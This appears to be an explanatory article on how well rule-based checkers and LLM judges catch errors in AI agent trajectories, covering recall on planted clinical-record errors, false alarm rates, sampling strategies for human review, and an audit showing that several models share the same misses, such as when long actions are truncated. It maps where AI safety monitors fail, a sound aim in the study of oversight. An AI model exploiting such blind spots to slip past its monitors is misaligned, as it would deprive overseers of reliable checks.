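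The checker and the judges missed different errors. Together they found slightly more than the 96% of errors expected if their misses had been independent. Adding more judges helped much less than adding the checker. The best single judge flagged faulty trajectories 81 percentage points more often than correct ones, and combining all six judges raised the gap to about 85 points.

Every error that both methods missed was a wrongly reported clinical value. In some of these cases, the judges noticed the error but didn't count it as a violation. In a review of 40 cases that judges had labelled safe, nine explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. A rubric that explicitly defined such contradictions as violations might have caught these errors.

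#### False alarms and the limits of planted errors

The effect on false alarms is less clear. Individual judges wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct trajectories. The checker flagged none, but only because Ghafouri had used the checker to select those trajectories. The paper doesn't give a false alarm rate for the majority of judges or for the combination. Given the individual rates, a majority of at least four of the six judges could have wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the correct trajectories.

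When errors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most of a judge's flags wrong. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of trajectories contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's flags would be correct.

The 97% recall was measured on planted errors. Each faulty trajectory contained one known type of error, and several of the checker's rules matched those types directly. Real agents may make several mistakes at once, or mistakes that no rule covers. The checker also found unplanted problems in 9 of 587 ordinary runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision.

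The evidence available to the judges mattered more than their instructions. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct trajectories and couldn't distinguish them from faulty ones. Also showing them how the record system responded to the agent's actions widened the gap between the flagging rates for faulty and correct trajectories by 39 percentage points. Changing the instructions, including adding a safety checklist, shifted the gap by at most 10 points.

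### Where should people look?

People can review the responses that a judge flags, the responses on which judges disagree, or a random share of those that no judge flags. The table applies these options to 10,000 responses, using the three judges whose recall depends on the kind of violation. The responses include 1,000 violations, of which half are plain and half are harder. The judges' false alarms are independent of one another.

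| What people review | Responses reviewed | Violations among them | What the review adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge's flags | 710 | 670 | Removes 40 false alarms but finds no misses |
| Disagreements among three judges | 564 | 445 | Finds violations that one or two judges missed |
| A random 500 of the responses no judge flagged | 500 | About 6 | Shows how many violations all three judges missed |

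Reviewing disagreements between the judges is the most efficient way to find missed violations. All three judges flag another 447, so after this review the team has found 892 of the 1,000. If it stopped there, it would not know about the other 108, which all three judges labelled safe.

Only the random sample can reveal those shared misses. It contained 6 violations in 500 responses, which implies about 108 among the 8,989 responses that no judge flagged. The 95% interval is about 50 to 233, so the judges and reviewers together have found between 79% and 95% of all violations. A team that mainly wants to block harmful responses should use most of its reviews on disagreements, with enough random checks to notice if the judges are all missing many violations. If the goal is to measure recall, more of the reviews should go to the random sample.

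#### An audit of unanimous labels

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) audited the cases on which judges agreed. Four language models searched company filings for numerical limits in debt agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. When all four found a limit, stronger models that read the full filing agreed in 138 of 140 cases. When none of the four found one, the stronger models found a limit in 16 of 220 cases.

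After weighting the sample to represent all filings, Gun estimates that all four models missed the same filings, about one in eight of those that stated a limit. Combining their labels therefore could not raise recall above about 88%. Language models also made the reference labels, so some misses may remain undetected.

All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared. For example, the models saw only selected passages, and the prompt didn't ask for every kind of limit the researcher wanted to count. Safety judges can have the same problem if they all read the same shortened response or incomplete policy. When Beno cut off long agent actions, recall fell to 65.2% for each of ten judges that had caught every violation in the full actions. Showing those judges the missing text would have helped, but replacing one with another would not.
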